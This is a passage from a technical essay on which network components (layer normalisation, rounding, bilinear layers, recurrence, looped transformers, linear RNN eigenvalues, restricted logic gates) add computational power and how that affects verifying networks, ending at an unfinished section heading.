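Layer normalisation first subtracts a layer's mean from each value, which is linear, and then divides by the standard deviation, which isn't. For example, the list (x, 0) has mean x/2, so the subtraction gives (x/2, −x/2). The standard deviation is |x|/2, so the division gives (1, −1) if x is positive and (−1, 1) if x is negative. Normalising a linear unit's output together with a zero therefore turns it into a threshold unit. In practice, programmers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which turns the jump into a steep S-shaped curve.

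*Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that split a layer into small groups and normalise each group separately. Each group can then provide one step of a staircase that approximates the target function. For a function of one input between 0 and 1 whose slope is never steeper than L, about L/(2e) groups are enough to keep the error within e. With L = 1 and e = 0.01, that is 51 groups. Such networks can also approximate functions of many inputs, and the result holds for the version of normalisation that only divides.

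Normalising a whole layer as one group is much weaker if it happens only once. With a single input x, the output is then a linear function of x divided by the square root of a quadratic, plus a constant, and its graph turns at most once. But cos(πx) equals 1, −1, 1 and −1 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. To keep the error below 1 at all four points, the output would have to alternate in sign, which takes at least two turns. So however wide the layer is, the network's maximum error is no lower than that of a network that always outputs 0.

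Repeating the normalisation removes this limit. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, proved that linear layers of just three units can sort m samples into two classes in any way we like, with a number of normalisations that grows only in proportion to m. Subtracting the mean leaves three values that sum to 0, which we can treat as a point in a plane. Dividing by the standard deviation then moves the point straight towards or away from the centre until it lands on a circle. The proof uses this to fold a line:

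1. Project all the samples onto a line, at an angle that keeps different samples apart.
2. Find the leftmost point and the next point to its right with the same label. Slide the line until these two are equally far to the left and right of the centre, and raise it above the centre.
3. Normalise. Points that were equally far to the left and right now have the same height on the circle.
4. Keep only the heights, which form a new line. The two chosen points have merged.

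Every point between the chosen two has the other label, and no point lies further left, so points with different labels never merge. We repeat steps 2 to 4 until the leftmost point is the only one with its label. A single threshold can then separate the classes.

If four points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are labelled A, B, A and B, no single threshold can separate the As from the Bs. The first fold maps both As to 0.71 and the Bs to 1 and 0.45. The second maps both Bs to 0.71 and both As to 0.998, so a threshold of 0.8 separates the As from the Bs.

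This construction memorises a list of samples, and its depth grows with the list. To test whether trained networks could use the same non-linearity, Ni and colleagues gave random labels to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best linear classifier learned 18.51% of the labels. Linear layers with layer normalisation learned 55.85%, and some networks that normalised in groups learned all of them. On randomly labelled handwritten digits, ordinary layer normalisation raised the share learned only from 15.38% to 19.44%.

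With the true CIFAR-10 labels, an image network without activation functions classified 86.66% of new photographs correctly when it normalised each position's values in 16 groups. It reached 62.85% with ordinary layer normalisation and only 39.3% with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation uses means and standard deviations taken from many examples, and these are fixed after training, so the operation becomes linear.

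### Rounding as an activation function

Rounding can let two linear units produce a threshold. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and one unit adds 1,000 to x while the next subtracts 1,000. Exact arithmetic would return x. Just above 1,000, however, this computer can represent only multiples of 10, so it returns 0 when x is 4 and 10 when x is 6.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that networks with no activation function can match any function on inputs between −1 and 1 if they use floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions. The match is exact except for the rounding of the function's output. The paper also shows that programs that only add and multiply floating-point numbers can reproduce any floating-point program that takes finite numbers and always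 halts. Such a network has only finitely many possible inputs to get right, but there are about two billion 32-bit numbers between −1 and 1, so a network that handles each one separately could be enormous.

Rounding can also reduce expressiveness. Some activation functions change only for inputs beyond the largest number the computer can store. Hwang and colleagues point out that networks with such an activation function can approximate any continuous function in exact arithmetic but not on the computer.

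OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network that learned to use rounding. The smallest positive 32-bit number with full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸, and some software rounds anything smaller in magnitude to 0. If we call this number s, then 2.5s − 1.6s + s should equal 1.9s. Adding the first two terms first gives 0.9s, which becomes 0, so the total is s. Adding the last two first gives −0.6s, which also becomes 0, so the total is 2.5s.

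The network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 10 outputs, with no activation functions. It divided its signals by 2¹²⁵ after the first layer, which brought them close to s, and scaled them back up at the end. Ordinary training can't exploit the rounding, because it calculates slopes as if the arithmetic were exact. OpenAI therefore used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and use the resulting scores to estimate which direction improves the network.

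| Training method | Accuracy on training digits | Accuracy on new digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies | over 99% | 96.7% |

The product of the three weight matrices would describe the first network well and the second badly, although both have the same architecture. For numbers of ordinary size, 32-bit rounding changes each result by less than one part in ten million, so a linear network is unlikely to become non-linear by accident.

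Coarser number formats make the effect easier to use. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) trained a small language model with 8-bit integer weights and no activation functions. The model's only non-linearity came from clipping results to the 8-bit integer range, −128 to 127.

### What a constraint has to cover

A linearity rule has to cover normalisation and arithmetic, just as a monotonicity rule has to cover softmax. But an operation that breaks one property may preserve another. Rounding is nonlinear, for example, but it never puts a larger number below a smaller one, so it can't make a monotone network non-monotone.

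| Operation | Linear? | Monotone? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | yes | yes |
| Batch normalisation after training | yes | yes, if it multiplies by positive numbers |
| Layer normalisation | no | no |
| Softmax | no | no |
| Rounding and clipping | no | yes |
| Multiplying two signals | no | yes, if neither can be negative |

### Bilinear layers

A bilinear unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, so it can compute AND as xy, or XOR as (x − y)(x − y). *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports that bilinear layers perform almost as well in language models as the best layers in common use.

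A single bilinear layer is easy to analyse because any weighted sum of its units is a quadratic, xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix with one entry for each pair of inputs. Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₙ, called eigenvectors, and matching numbers λ₁, …, λₙ, called eigenvalues, such that

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + … + λₙ(vₙ·x)²

For example, xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². The directions don't interact, so we can study each one separately and ignore those with small eigenvalues. Pearce and colleagues found that only a few directions mattered much in small image classifiers, and that these often looked like parts of the digit or garment being recognised.

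The largest eigenvalue is also the layer's highest output among all inputs of length 1, and it is quick to compute. But if each entry of the input must be 0 or 1, finding the highest output is NP-hard. Suppose we divide the nodes of a graph into two groups, labelled 0 and 1. For an edge joining nodes with labels x and y, (x − y)² is 1 if the nodes are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so adding up these terms counts the edges between the groups. The layer can compute this sum with one bilinear unit per edge, and finding the division that maximizes it is a standard NP-hard problem.

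A second bilinear layer multiplies quadratics together, which gives polynomials of degree 4. As with repeated squaring, the degree doubles with each layer and reaches 1,024 after ten. With 100 inputs and no biases, each output has 5,050 coefficients after one layer, about 4.4 million after two, and about 10¹⁴⁴ after ten. Above degree 2, a polynomial generally can't be separated into independent terms along perpendicular directions.

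If P ≠ NP, no other method can give fast answers for every stack. For inputs of 0 and 1, a unit that computes xy acts as an AND gate, and the next layer can negate the result with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1. Bilinear layers with biases can therefore rebuild any circuit of AND and NOT gates without becoming much larger than the circuit. This means premise 2 of the argument against relying on simple parts holds for them.

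We can still analyse each layer of a stack separately, but only once we know which combinations of its outputs matter to later layers. Pearce and colleagues find these combinations with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to pick out recurring features in a model's activity. The analysis then depends on the autoencoders' training data as well as on the weights.

Limiting the number of bilinear layers does restrict what the network can compute. Three layers give a polynomial of degree at most 8, however many units they have, so if there is only one input, the graph can cross any given height at most eight times unless it is flat. *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (Ismailov, 2024) cites the general theorem for ordinary units: one hidden layer with a continuous activation function can approximate every continuous function if and only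 if the activation isn't a polynomial. Layer normalisation between bilinear layers would remove the limit on degree, because dividing by a standard deviation doesn't give a polynomial.

### Sums and functions of one variable

The formula for xy above uses only addition and squaring, and squaring is a function of one variable. In 1900, David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables can't be built from continuous functions of two. Vladimir Arnold disproved this in 1957 by extending the work of his supervisor, Andrey Kolmogorov. Kolmogorov soon showed that addition and functions of one variable are enough.

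Morris (2020), in *Hilbert 13*, gives a modern version of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. For inputs between 0 and 1, every continuous function f of n variables, where n is at least 2, can be written exactly as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(s₁) + … + g(s₂ₙ₊₁), where sₖ = λ₁φₖ(x₁) + … + λₙφₖ(xₙ)

The inner functions φₖ and the numbers λ₁, …, λₙ are the same for every f, and only the outer function g changes. For two variables, five inner functions and one outer function are enough.

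This is easy if the functions don't have to be continuous. *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) uses the following method to explain the theorem. To combine x = 0.27 and y = 0.81, we spread out their digits to get 0.2070 and 0.0801, then add them to get 0.2871. This number contains both inputs, so g can separate the digits and return f(0.27, 0.81). The method works for any function, but g jumps even when f is as simple as f(x, y) = y. In that case g(0.2) is 0, because every digit after the first is 0. At numbers just below 0.2, such as 0.199999, the digits belonging to y are all nines, so g is almost 1.

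The real theorem avoids these jumps by using several overlapping grids. In outline, for two variables, each inner function is nearly flat on many short intervals and has a different value on each. This divides the input square into small blocks with gaps between them, and sₖ gives each block its own address. The outer function stores a small positive or negative number at each address, depending on the sign of f there. Every point lies inside a block in at least three of the five grids, so the numbers stored for those blocks outweigh whatever the other grids contribute. One round leaves an error of at most 8/9 of f's largest value, and repeating the process on the remaining error makes it as small as we like.

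So the inner functions give each input an address, and the outer function looks up the value of f at that address. This is why both can be very irregular. Schmidt-Hieber compares the inner functions to the Cantor function, which is flat almost everywhere but still climbs continuously from 0 to 1, and notes that the outer function can vary wildly even when f is smooth. For one explicit inner function, *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) proves only that moving the input by d moves the output by at most a constant times dᵃ, where a is about 0.3 if the construction uses decimal digits. When d is a ten-billionth, dᵃ is still about a thousandth.

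Better choices can remove some of this roughness but not all of it. Morris reports that the inner functions can be 1-Lipschitz, but that the theorem is false if all the functions must have continuous derivatives, as Anatoliy Vitushkin showed in 1954. The inner functions can also be strictly increasing, so any decrease in f must come from the outer function.

Smooth functions of one variable are enough if we accept a small error and use more of them. Ordinary networks are already built this way, since multiplying an input by a weight and applying an activation function are both operations on one variable. So requiring every part to be a sum or a function of one variable excludes nothing that ordinary networks can do. This requirement limits what a network can compute only if the network must stop after adding up functions of single inputs, as the additive models in the first section do.

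One-variable functions are appealing because people can plot them, but a plot may not reveal much about what a unit computes. Ismailov constructs a smooth activation function whose graph contains every polynomial with rational coefficients, one after another along the number line. A single unit with this activation can approximate any continuous function on an interval, and its bias selects which polynomial to use. Every such unit has the same activation graph, so we have to look up a unit's bias to find out what it computes.

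## What can a simple layer compute when it is run again and again?

A single layer of about a thousand simple units can run any computer program if its outputs are repeatedly fed back in as inputs. Repeating a layer therefore overcomes most constraints on its units, but a restriction on how each step changes the network's memory can still limit what the network computes, no matter how many times the layer runs.

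### Recurrence, looping and Turing completeness

Recurrent and looped networks both use one set of weights many times. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each item. A looped network applies the same layers to its own output several times before it gives an answer. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) calls the first horizontal recurrence, which carries information along a sequence, and the second vertical recurrence, which adds steps of computation on the same item.

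A loop that runs for a number of steps fixed in advance is equivalent to a deep network with identical layers. N units that run for T steps unfold into a loop-free network of NT units, so 1,000 units running for a million steps are equivalent to a loop-free network of a billion units. A loop can compute something that loop-free networks can't only if the number of steps isn't fixed in advance.

The standard model of computation without such a limit is the Turing machine. It has a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves one cell left or right. Any computer program can be translated into such a machine. A kind of network is Turing complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, some network of that kind computes it too. As *Position* (2026) notes, this requires each network to accept inputs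 of any length. Boolean circuits and ordinary networks without loops each accept inputs of only one length, so neither can be Turing complete, whatever their parts are.

### A stack inside one number

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that recurrent networks are Turing complete. Its networks use the activation function σ, which returns 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. Two ReLU units can compute σ, since σ(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

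The network needs unlimited memory but has a fixed number of units, so each unit's value has to hold more and more information. Siegelmann and Sontag store a whole stack of bits in one value. A stack is a pile that we can use only from the top, by pushing a new bit onto it, reading the top bit or popping the top bit off. They write the stack as a fraction in base 4, with the top bit first, using the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. An empty stack is 0. If q is the current value, the operations are:

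- push bit a: q becomes q/4 + (2a + 1)/4
- top bit: σ(4q − 2)
- pop: q becomes 4q − 2 × (top bit) − 1
- is anything there? σ(4q), which is 1 if so and 0 if not

Suppose we push 1, then 0, then 1 onto an empty stack. The value goes from 0 to 3/4, then to 7/16, then to 55/64, which is 0.313 in base 4. Popping takes it back through the same values:

| | q | In base 4 | 4q − 2 | Top bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
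| All three bits | 55/64 | 0.313 | 1.44 | 1 |
| After one pop | 7/16 | 0.13 | −0.25 | 0 |
| After two pops | 3/4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| After three pops | 0 | 0 | −2 | none |

This works because the unused digits leave a gap between the possible values of q. If the top bit is 0, q lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, q lies between 3/4 and 1. The function σ(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1 in the gap between 1/2 and 3/4. Ordinary binary has no such gap, since fractions like 0.0111 and 0.1000 differ in their first digit but get arbitrarily close as digits are added. No continuous function could therefore always read the first digit correctly.

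Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape. One contains everything to the left of the current cell and the other contains the rest, so moving along the tape means popping a bit from one stack and pushing it onto the other. The machine's rules are a finite table, which logic gates can implement.

The network must also be able to leave a stack alone or pop it, depending on a control signal c that is 0 or 1. This seems to require multiplying by c, and an earlier researcher had conjectured that multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag do it with sums and σ alone. If t is the top bit, the new value is

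σ(4q − 2t + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c)

When c is 1, the first term equals the popped stack and the second is 0. When c is 0, the total inside the first σ is negative, so the first term is 0 and the second equals q. In the example, with q = 55/64 and t = 1, the formula gives 7/16 if c is 1 and 55/64 if c is 0.

A network of 1,058 such units can run any program, given the program as part of its input. It takes about four steps for each step of the Turing machine it simulates, plus the time to read the input. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) implements the construction as software that converts a description of a machine into network weights without training. One example checks whether the brackets in a string match, using one stack for the unread input and another for the unmatched open brackets.

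All of this is still possible without negative weights. Since σ(1 − x) = 1 − σ(x), the doubling that removes NOT gates from a circuit works here too. A network of at most 2,116 monotone units can then run any program, provided that the starting values and inputs come with their complements.

### A computer with one instruction

Similarly, a computer with unlimited memory can run any program by repeatedly using a single simple instruction, SUBLEQ, which stands for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(a, b, c) subtracts the number in memory cell a from the number in cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to line c. Otherwise, it continues with the next line.

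Three lines are enough to add x to y, using a spare cell z that starts at 0:

1. SUBLEQ(x, z, 2) sets z to −x.
2. SUBLEQ(z, y, 3) sets y to y + x.
3. SUBLEQ(z, z, 4) sets z back to 0.

Each jump here leads to the next line anyway. The third line always gives 0, so changing its 4 to another line number would make the program jump to that line every time.

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, built a transformer that runs SUBLEQ programs. Its input contains the program, the memory and a scratchpad, and each pass through its nine layers executes one instruction:

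1. An attention layer finds the line that the program counter points to and copies it to the scratchpad.
2. Attention fetches the two numbers from memory.
3. ReLU layers subtract one from the other.
4. Attention writes the result back to memory.
5. ReLU layers check the sign and update the program counter.

Attention finds the right cell by comparing addresses made of +1s and −1s. The dot product of a ten-digit address with itself is 10, while two different addresses give at most 8, so a sufficiently sharp softmax puts almost all its weight on the match. For a whole number m, the sign check can be 1 − ReLU(m) + ReLU(m − 1), which is 1 if m is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. Longer programs need more passes through the same layers.

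Attention isn't necessary either. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (Liang, Sha and colleagues, 2024) shows that 23 layers of ordinary ReLU units, run in a loop, can execute SUBLEQ. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) fits 22 instructions into 8 transformer layers by turning every operation into a subtraction that all the instructions share. The last layer resets drifted values to exactly +1 or −1 so that errors don't build up. Loom has 4.7 million parameters and runs programs compiled from a subset of C, including a 210-instruction Snake game and a 284-instruction Sudoku solver.

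Turkcan derived Loom's weights by hand, so the purpose of each one is known, and they are the same for every program. Studying the weights shows how the computer works, but not whether it will play Snake or solve a Sudoku, because the program is in the input. This would remain true under any constraint that permits the weights Loom uses.

### Loops through written text

A language model that writes out its reasoning also runs in a loop. It adds one token, a word or piece of a word, to the text, then rereads the text to produce the next. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that this loop is enough for Turing completeness even if the number of parameters and the precision of every number are fixed. The model treats its recent text as a queue, reading a symbol from the front and adding one at the back. It can simulate a Turing machine by going around the queue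 repeatedly. The model must be able to look back over a stretch of text about as long as the machine's tape, but not over the whole history of the computation. A single such model can run any program described in its prompt.

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, move part of this computation out of the text. Their model applies one block of layers L times before it writes each token, and each repetition does the work of one written step. With L = 10, it writes a tenth as many tokens and looks back over a tenth as much text. The proof assumes that the model's input is already arranged correctly in memory at the start. Zhou and Lu conjecture that in real models too, the number of written tokens need not reflect how many steps the model computed. If so, opaque serial depth would be a better measure of unread reasoning than the length of the text.

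Hidden loops can also be faster than written reasoning. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that a looped transformer can evaluate all the gates at one level of a circuit at once, while the paper's method for written reasoning evaluates one gate per token. Computing the XOR of 1,024 bits with a tree of two-input XOR gates takes 1,023 gates but only 10 levels, so the looped model needs about 10 loops, while written reasoning needs about 1,000 tokens. However, the looped model must be large enough to hold a whole level. Written reasoning has an advantage on some counting problems that are too hard to solve exactly, because a model that picks its tokens at random can estimate the answer, whereas the loops studied in the paper are deterministic.

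### Do these results apply to real networks?

The usual objection is that the proofs assume resources no real network has. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) points out that Siegelmann and Sontag's result needs infinite precision and unlimited extra steps. Their construction uses two binary digits for each bit on the stack, so a 32-bit floating-point number, which has 24 significant binary digits, can hold a stack of only about 12 bits. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) studies recurrent networks with the precision that computers provide.

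With finite precision, a recurrent network has finitely many possible states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks can then recognise exactly the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Such a machine cannot check whether brackets match when they can be nested to any depth, because it would have to keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets.

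Fixed precision doesn't rule out Turing completeness if the memory can grow somewhere else, as the 2025 result shows. But something has to grow in every construction:

| Construction | What grows with the memory needed |
|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | Number of digits in a unit's value |
| Giannou and colleagues | Length of the input sequence and, slowly, the width of the layers |
| Liang and colleagues | Number of units in each layer |
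| *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* | Length of text the model can look back at |

So no real network is Turing complete. A laptop isn't either, because its memory is finite, but its programs can still be hard to analyse. In principle, we can find out whether a finite machine will ever stop by running it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state. But Loom's standard configuration has 64 memory cells of 8 bits each, which can be in about 10¹⁵⁴ different states, so waiting for a repeat could take far longer than the age of the universe.

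In general, deciding whether a loop with limited memory will ever output 1 is PSPACE-complete, even for a single known input. This makes it at least as hard as every problem in the first section's table. For a network without loops, the same question is easy because we can just run the network once.

Another objection is that proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training would find them. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) makes this point about its own proof that one fixed transformer can compute anything with the right prompt. Giannou and colleagues likewise warn that their design has nothing in common with how people train language models. This is a good reason not to assume that a trained model contains a general-purpose computer. But it doesn't justify a guarantee based only on a constraint, because such a guarantee has to cover every network that obeys the constraint,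 including those people build by hand.

### What unbounded loops do to guarantees

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program given unlimited memory and steps, whether it eventually halts. Siegelmann and Sontag's construction extends this result to networks, so no algorithm can decide, for every network of their kind, whether a given unit ever reaches 0 or whether the values ever stop changing.

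Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to every question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, suppose an algorithm could tell, for any looped network, whether some input makes it output 1. To find out whether a program halts, we could build a network that ignores its input, runs the program and outputs 1 if the program finishes. The algorithm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The proof for other properties is similar, except that when the program finishes, the network behaves like some network that has the property.

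Questions about a network of simple units can still be undecidable, depending on which simple function the units use. In a loop of threshold units, every value is 0 or 1, so there are finitely many states and an algorithm can decide all these questions, though it may be slow. Siegelmann and Sontag report that the question about reaching 0 also appears to be decidable when the units are linear. That question becomes undecidable with their own activation function, which is like a mixture of the two, linear in the middle and flat at the ends.

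Some guarantees are still possible despite Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns only what a network computes, so we can still check, for example, whether it has any negative weights. We can also limit the number of steps, which turns the loop back into an ordinary deep network. Finally, a constraint can guarantee a property for every network that obeys it, so we don't have to check each one. This works for properties that are closed under composition. If one step of a loop is monotone or 1-Lipschitz in the state, so are a million steps.

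A Lipschitz limit of 1 on each step would break Siegelmann and Sontag's construction. Popping a stack multiplies q by 4, so it also multiplies the difference between two stacks with the same top bit by 4. Repeated pops make a bit deep in the fraction large enough to read. Limiting how much a step can stretch or shrink the state may therefore restrict a loop in a way that limiting the signs of the weights does not.

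### Why positive eigenvalues can't keep track of parity

Linear recurrent networks, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, show such a limit at work in networks that people train. They are an alternative to transformers that needs less computation on long texts. Each layer updates its state h by the rule

hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

where xₜ is the current input. The matrix A and the vector B can depend on the input in complicated ways, and ordinary non-linear layers turn the state into an output. But once the input is known, the new state is a linear function of the old one.

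Parity is the XOR of all the bits so far, so it depends on whether the number of ones is odd. A network can keep track of it with a state of just one number:

hₜ = (1 − 2xₜ)hₜ₋₁, starting from h₀ = 1

The multiplier is 1 when the input is 0 and −1 when the input is 1, so every 1 flips the sign of the state. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, a state that starts at 1 becomes −1, −1, 1 and then −1. It ends up negative because the input has an odd number of ones.

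The multiplier of −1 is essential. Suppose the input is an endless string of ones and the multiplier is some a ≥ 0, so that each step replaces h with ah + b. If a is less than 1, the state moves towards a fixed value, and rounding eventually makes it stop. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, a state that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. If a = b = 1, the state counts the ones, and a later layer could check whether the count is odd, but only until a 32-bit state reaches 16,777,216, where adding 1 gives a number that rounds back to the same value. If a is greater than 1, the state either stays where it is or grows until it reaches the largest number the computer can store. In every case the state eventually stops changing, so it can't track the correct answer, which keeps alternating.

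When the state has many numbers, the eigenvalues of A take the place of the multiplier. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues prove in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) that, with finite precision, no such network can compute parity for sequences of every length if all its eigenvalues are real and at least 0. Adding layers doesn't help. On a long string of ones, the first layer's output eventually becomes constant, so the second layer's output does too, and so on up to the last layer.

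Complemented inputs get around a ban on negative weights, but they can't get around this limit, because A and B can already be any functions of the input. The limit applies to the matrix's eigenvalues, not its entries. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two matrices that a DeltaNet layer might use. One replaces both numbers in a two-number state with their average, and its eigenvalues are 1 and 0. The other swaps the two numbers, and its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Neither matrix contains a negative number, but only the swap can keep track of parity, by exchanging (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every 1 in the input. Averaging turns both states into (0.5, 0.5), so no later step can recover which one it was.

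### What happened when researchers lifted the limit

The usual versions of Mamba and DeltaNet keep their eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range to between −1 and 1, which takes only a small change to the formula for A and no extra computation. It also keeps the state from growing out of control, since no eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size. They trained networks on sequences of 3 to 40 items and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. In the table, 0 is the score for random guessing and 1 is perfect, and each score is the best of three runs:

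| Network | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic | The same with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

So training found the solution to parity once the constraint allowed it. Mamba's low score on modular arithmetic is consistent with another theorem in the paper. Counting in threes requires a state that cycles through three values, as in a rotation by a third of a turn, which has eigenvalues that aren't real numbers. Mamba multiplies each number in its state separately by a real number, so on a constant input it can alternate between two values but can't cycle through three. DeltaNet can reflect its state across a line, and two reflections make a rotation. With enough reflections per step and enough layers, a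 network like DeltaNet can recognise every regular language, which is as much as any recurrent network with finite precision can do.

Merrill and colleagues tested the same change on short programs that repeatedly swap the values of five variables. The network had to predict one variable's final value, so guessing is right 20% of the time. A linear recurrent network with negative eigenvalues stayed nearly perfect, but one without them was right only 22% of the time after 128 updates. A hybrid that also had attention layers was nearly perfect with negative eigenvalues and reached 36% without them. On a task that only required looking up a bit in a long list, removing the negative eigenvalues made no difference to the hybrid and very little to the recurrent network.

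It is less clear how much the limit matters for ordinary language. In Grazzi and colleagues' experiments, models with up to 1.3 billion parameters predicted general text about equally well with and without negative eigenvalues, although DeltaNet improved on code and mathematics with them. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid uses negative eigenvalues in three quarters of its layers, and it matched an earlier transformer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% less training data. But that experiment compared a hybrid with a transformer, so it doesn't show how much the eigenvalues contributed. Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use a similar recurrent layer without negative eigenvalues.

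The parity theorem also applies only to a network that does not read its own output. A model that writes down the parity after each bit can compute the next parity from just the previous one and the next bit, which a small ReLU network can do. To preserve the limit, a constraint would have to cover the loop through the generated text as well as the loop inside the layers.

Where the limit does apply, it guarantees that a linear recurrent network with finite precision and no negative or complex eigenvalues will settle on a constant output if the same input repeats for long enough. Siegelmann and Sontag's networks can't have this guarantee, because no algorithm can decide in general whether their values ever settle. But the guarantee covers little else. The layers that turn the state into an output are ordinary non-linear networks, so the hard questions in the first section's table remain hard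 even when the sequence has only one item.

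## Does restricting the gates make a network easier to check?

Restricting the gates makes it easier to check whether a network can ever output 1, provided no combination of the permitted gates computes "x and not y". Other questions may stay hard. For a network with only AND and OR gates, for example, one run is enough to tell whether the output can ever be 1, but counting the input combinations that make it 1 is as hard as for any circuit.

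### Finding a solution and counting solutions

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any input makes a circuit output 1. We can check a proposed input by running the circuit once, but finding one that works may be much harder. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

Counting the inputs that give a 1 is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any, since we can decide that from the count. Counting can be hard even when finding one such input is easy. Arora and Barak's *Complexity of counting* quotes Leslie Valiant's 1979 observation that this is true of many combinatorial problems.

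### Lewis's theorem

A formula is a circuit in which each gate feeds only one other gate. Harry Lewis proved in 1979 that satisfiability for formulas built from a fixed set of gates is NP-complete if the gates can build x AND NOT y, and that otherwise a fast algorithm exists. The theorem also holds for circuits in general, and Böhler and colleagues give a short proof of both versions.

To prove that circuits of x AND NOT y gates are hard to check, we turn any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into one of them:

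1. Rewrite the circuit using only x AND NOT y and the constant 1. Each NOT takes one gate, each AND takes two and each OR takes three.
2. Replace the constant 1 with a new input t.
3. Add two gates at the end, so that the new output is the AND of the old output and t.

The new circuit outputs 0 when t is 0 and gives the same output as the original when t is 1. So it can output 1 if and only if the original can, and a fast satisfiability algorithm for the new kind of circuit would solve satisfiability in general.

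Formulas need more care because x AND y becomes x AND NOT (x AND NOT y), which contains x twice. In a long chain of ANDs, the number of copies could double at every step. Böhler and colleagues avoid this by starting with an AND of short ORs, for which satisfiability is already NP-complete, and arranging the ANDs as a balanced tree. A tree that combines 1,000 ORs has only 10 levels, so the doubling multiplies the formula's size by at most about 1,000.

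The proof shows that a restriction can limit what a network computes without making it easier to check. Circuits of x AND NOT y gates always output 0 when every input is 0, so they can't compute NOT, but satisfiability is as hard for them as for any circuit. It is also as hard for McCulloch and Pitts's loop-free networks, which contain "and not" units, and for circuits of the AND, OR and XOR gates that Ghoukasian and Kratsios chose for being easy to interpret. This holds for those circuits even without negated inputs, because x XOR (x AND y) equals x AND NOT y.

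For the other half of the theorem, Post's list of closed classes shows that if a set of gates can't build x AND NOT y, all its gates belong to one of four classes. Satisfiability is easy for each:

- **1-preserving gates.** The all-ones input always gives a 1, so the answer is always yes.
- **Self-dual gates.** Reversing every input reverses the output, so either the all-ones input or the all-zeros input gives a 1. The answer is again always yes.
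- **Monotone gates.** If any input gives a 1, the all-ones input does too, so one run is enough.
- **Affine gates.** The output is the XOR of some of the inputs, possibly reversed. We can run the circuit on the all-zeros input, then switch on each input by itself to see which ones matter. If none matters, the output is constant. Otherwise the circuit can output 1.

*The Complexity of Propositional Implication* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2008) treats XOR formulas that must all be true at once as linear equations in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, then solves them quickly. For example, x + y = 1 and y + z = 1 add up to x + z = 0, so x XOR y, y XOR z and x XOR z can't all be true.

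Deciding whether a circuit can output one value may be easy even when deciding whether it can output the other is hard. A circuit of 1-preserving gates outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, but deciding whether it can ever output 0 is as hard as satisfiability. Suppose we negate all the inputs and the output of a circuit of x AND NOT y gates, then push the negations through the gates. Each gate becomes x OR NOT y, which is 1-preserving, and the new circuit can output 0 exactly when the old one could output 1.

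### One ReLU unit computes "x and not y"

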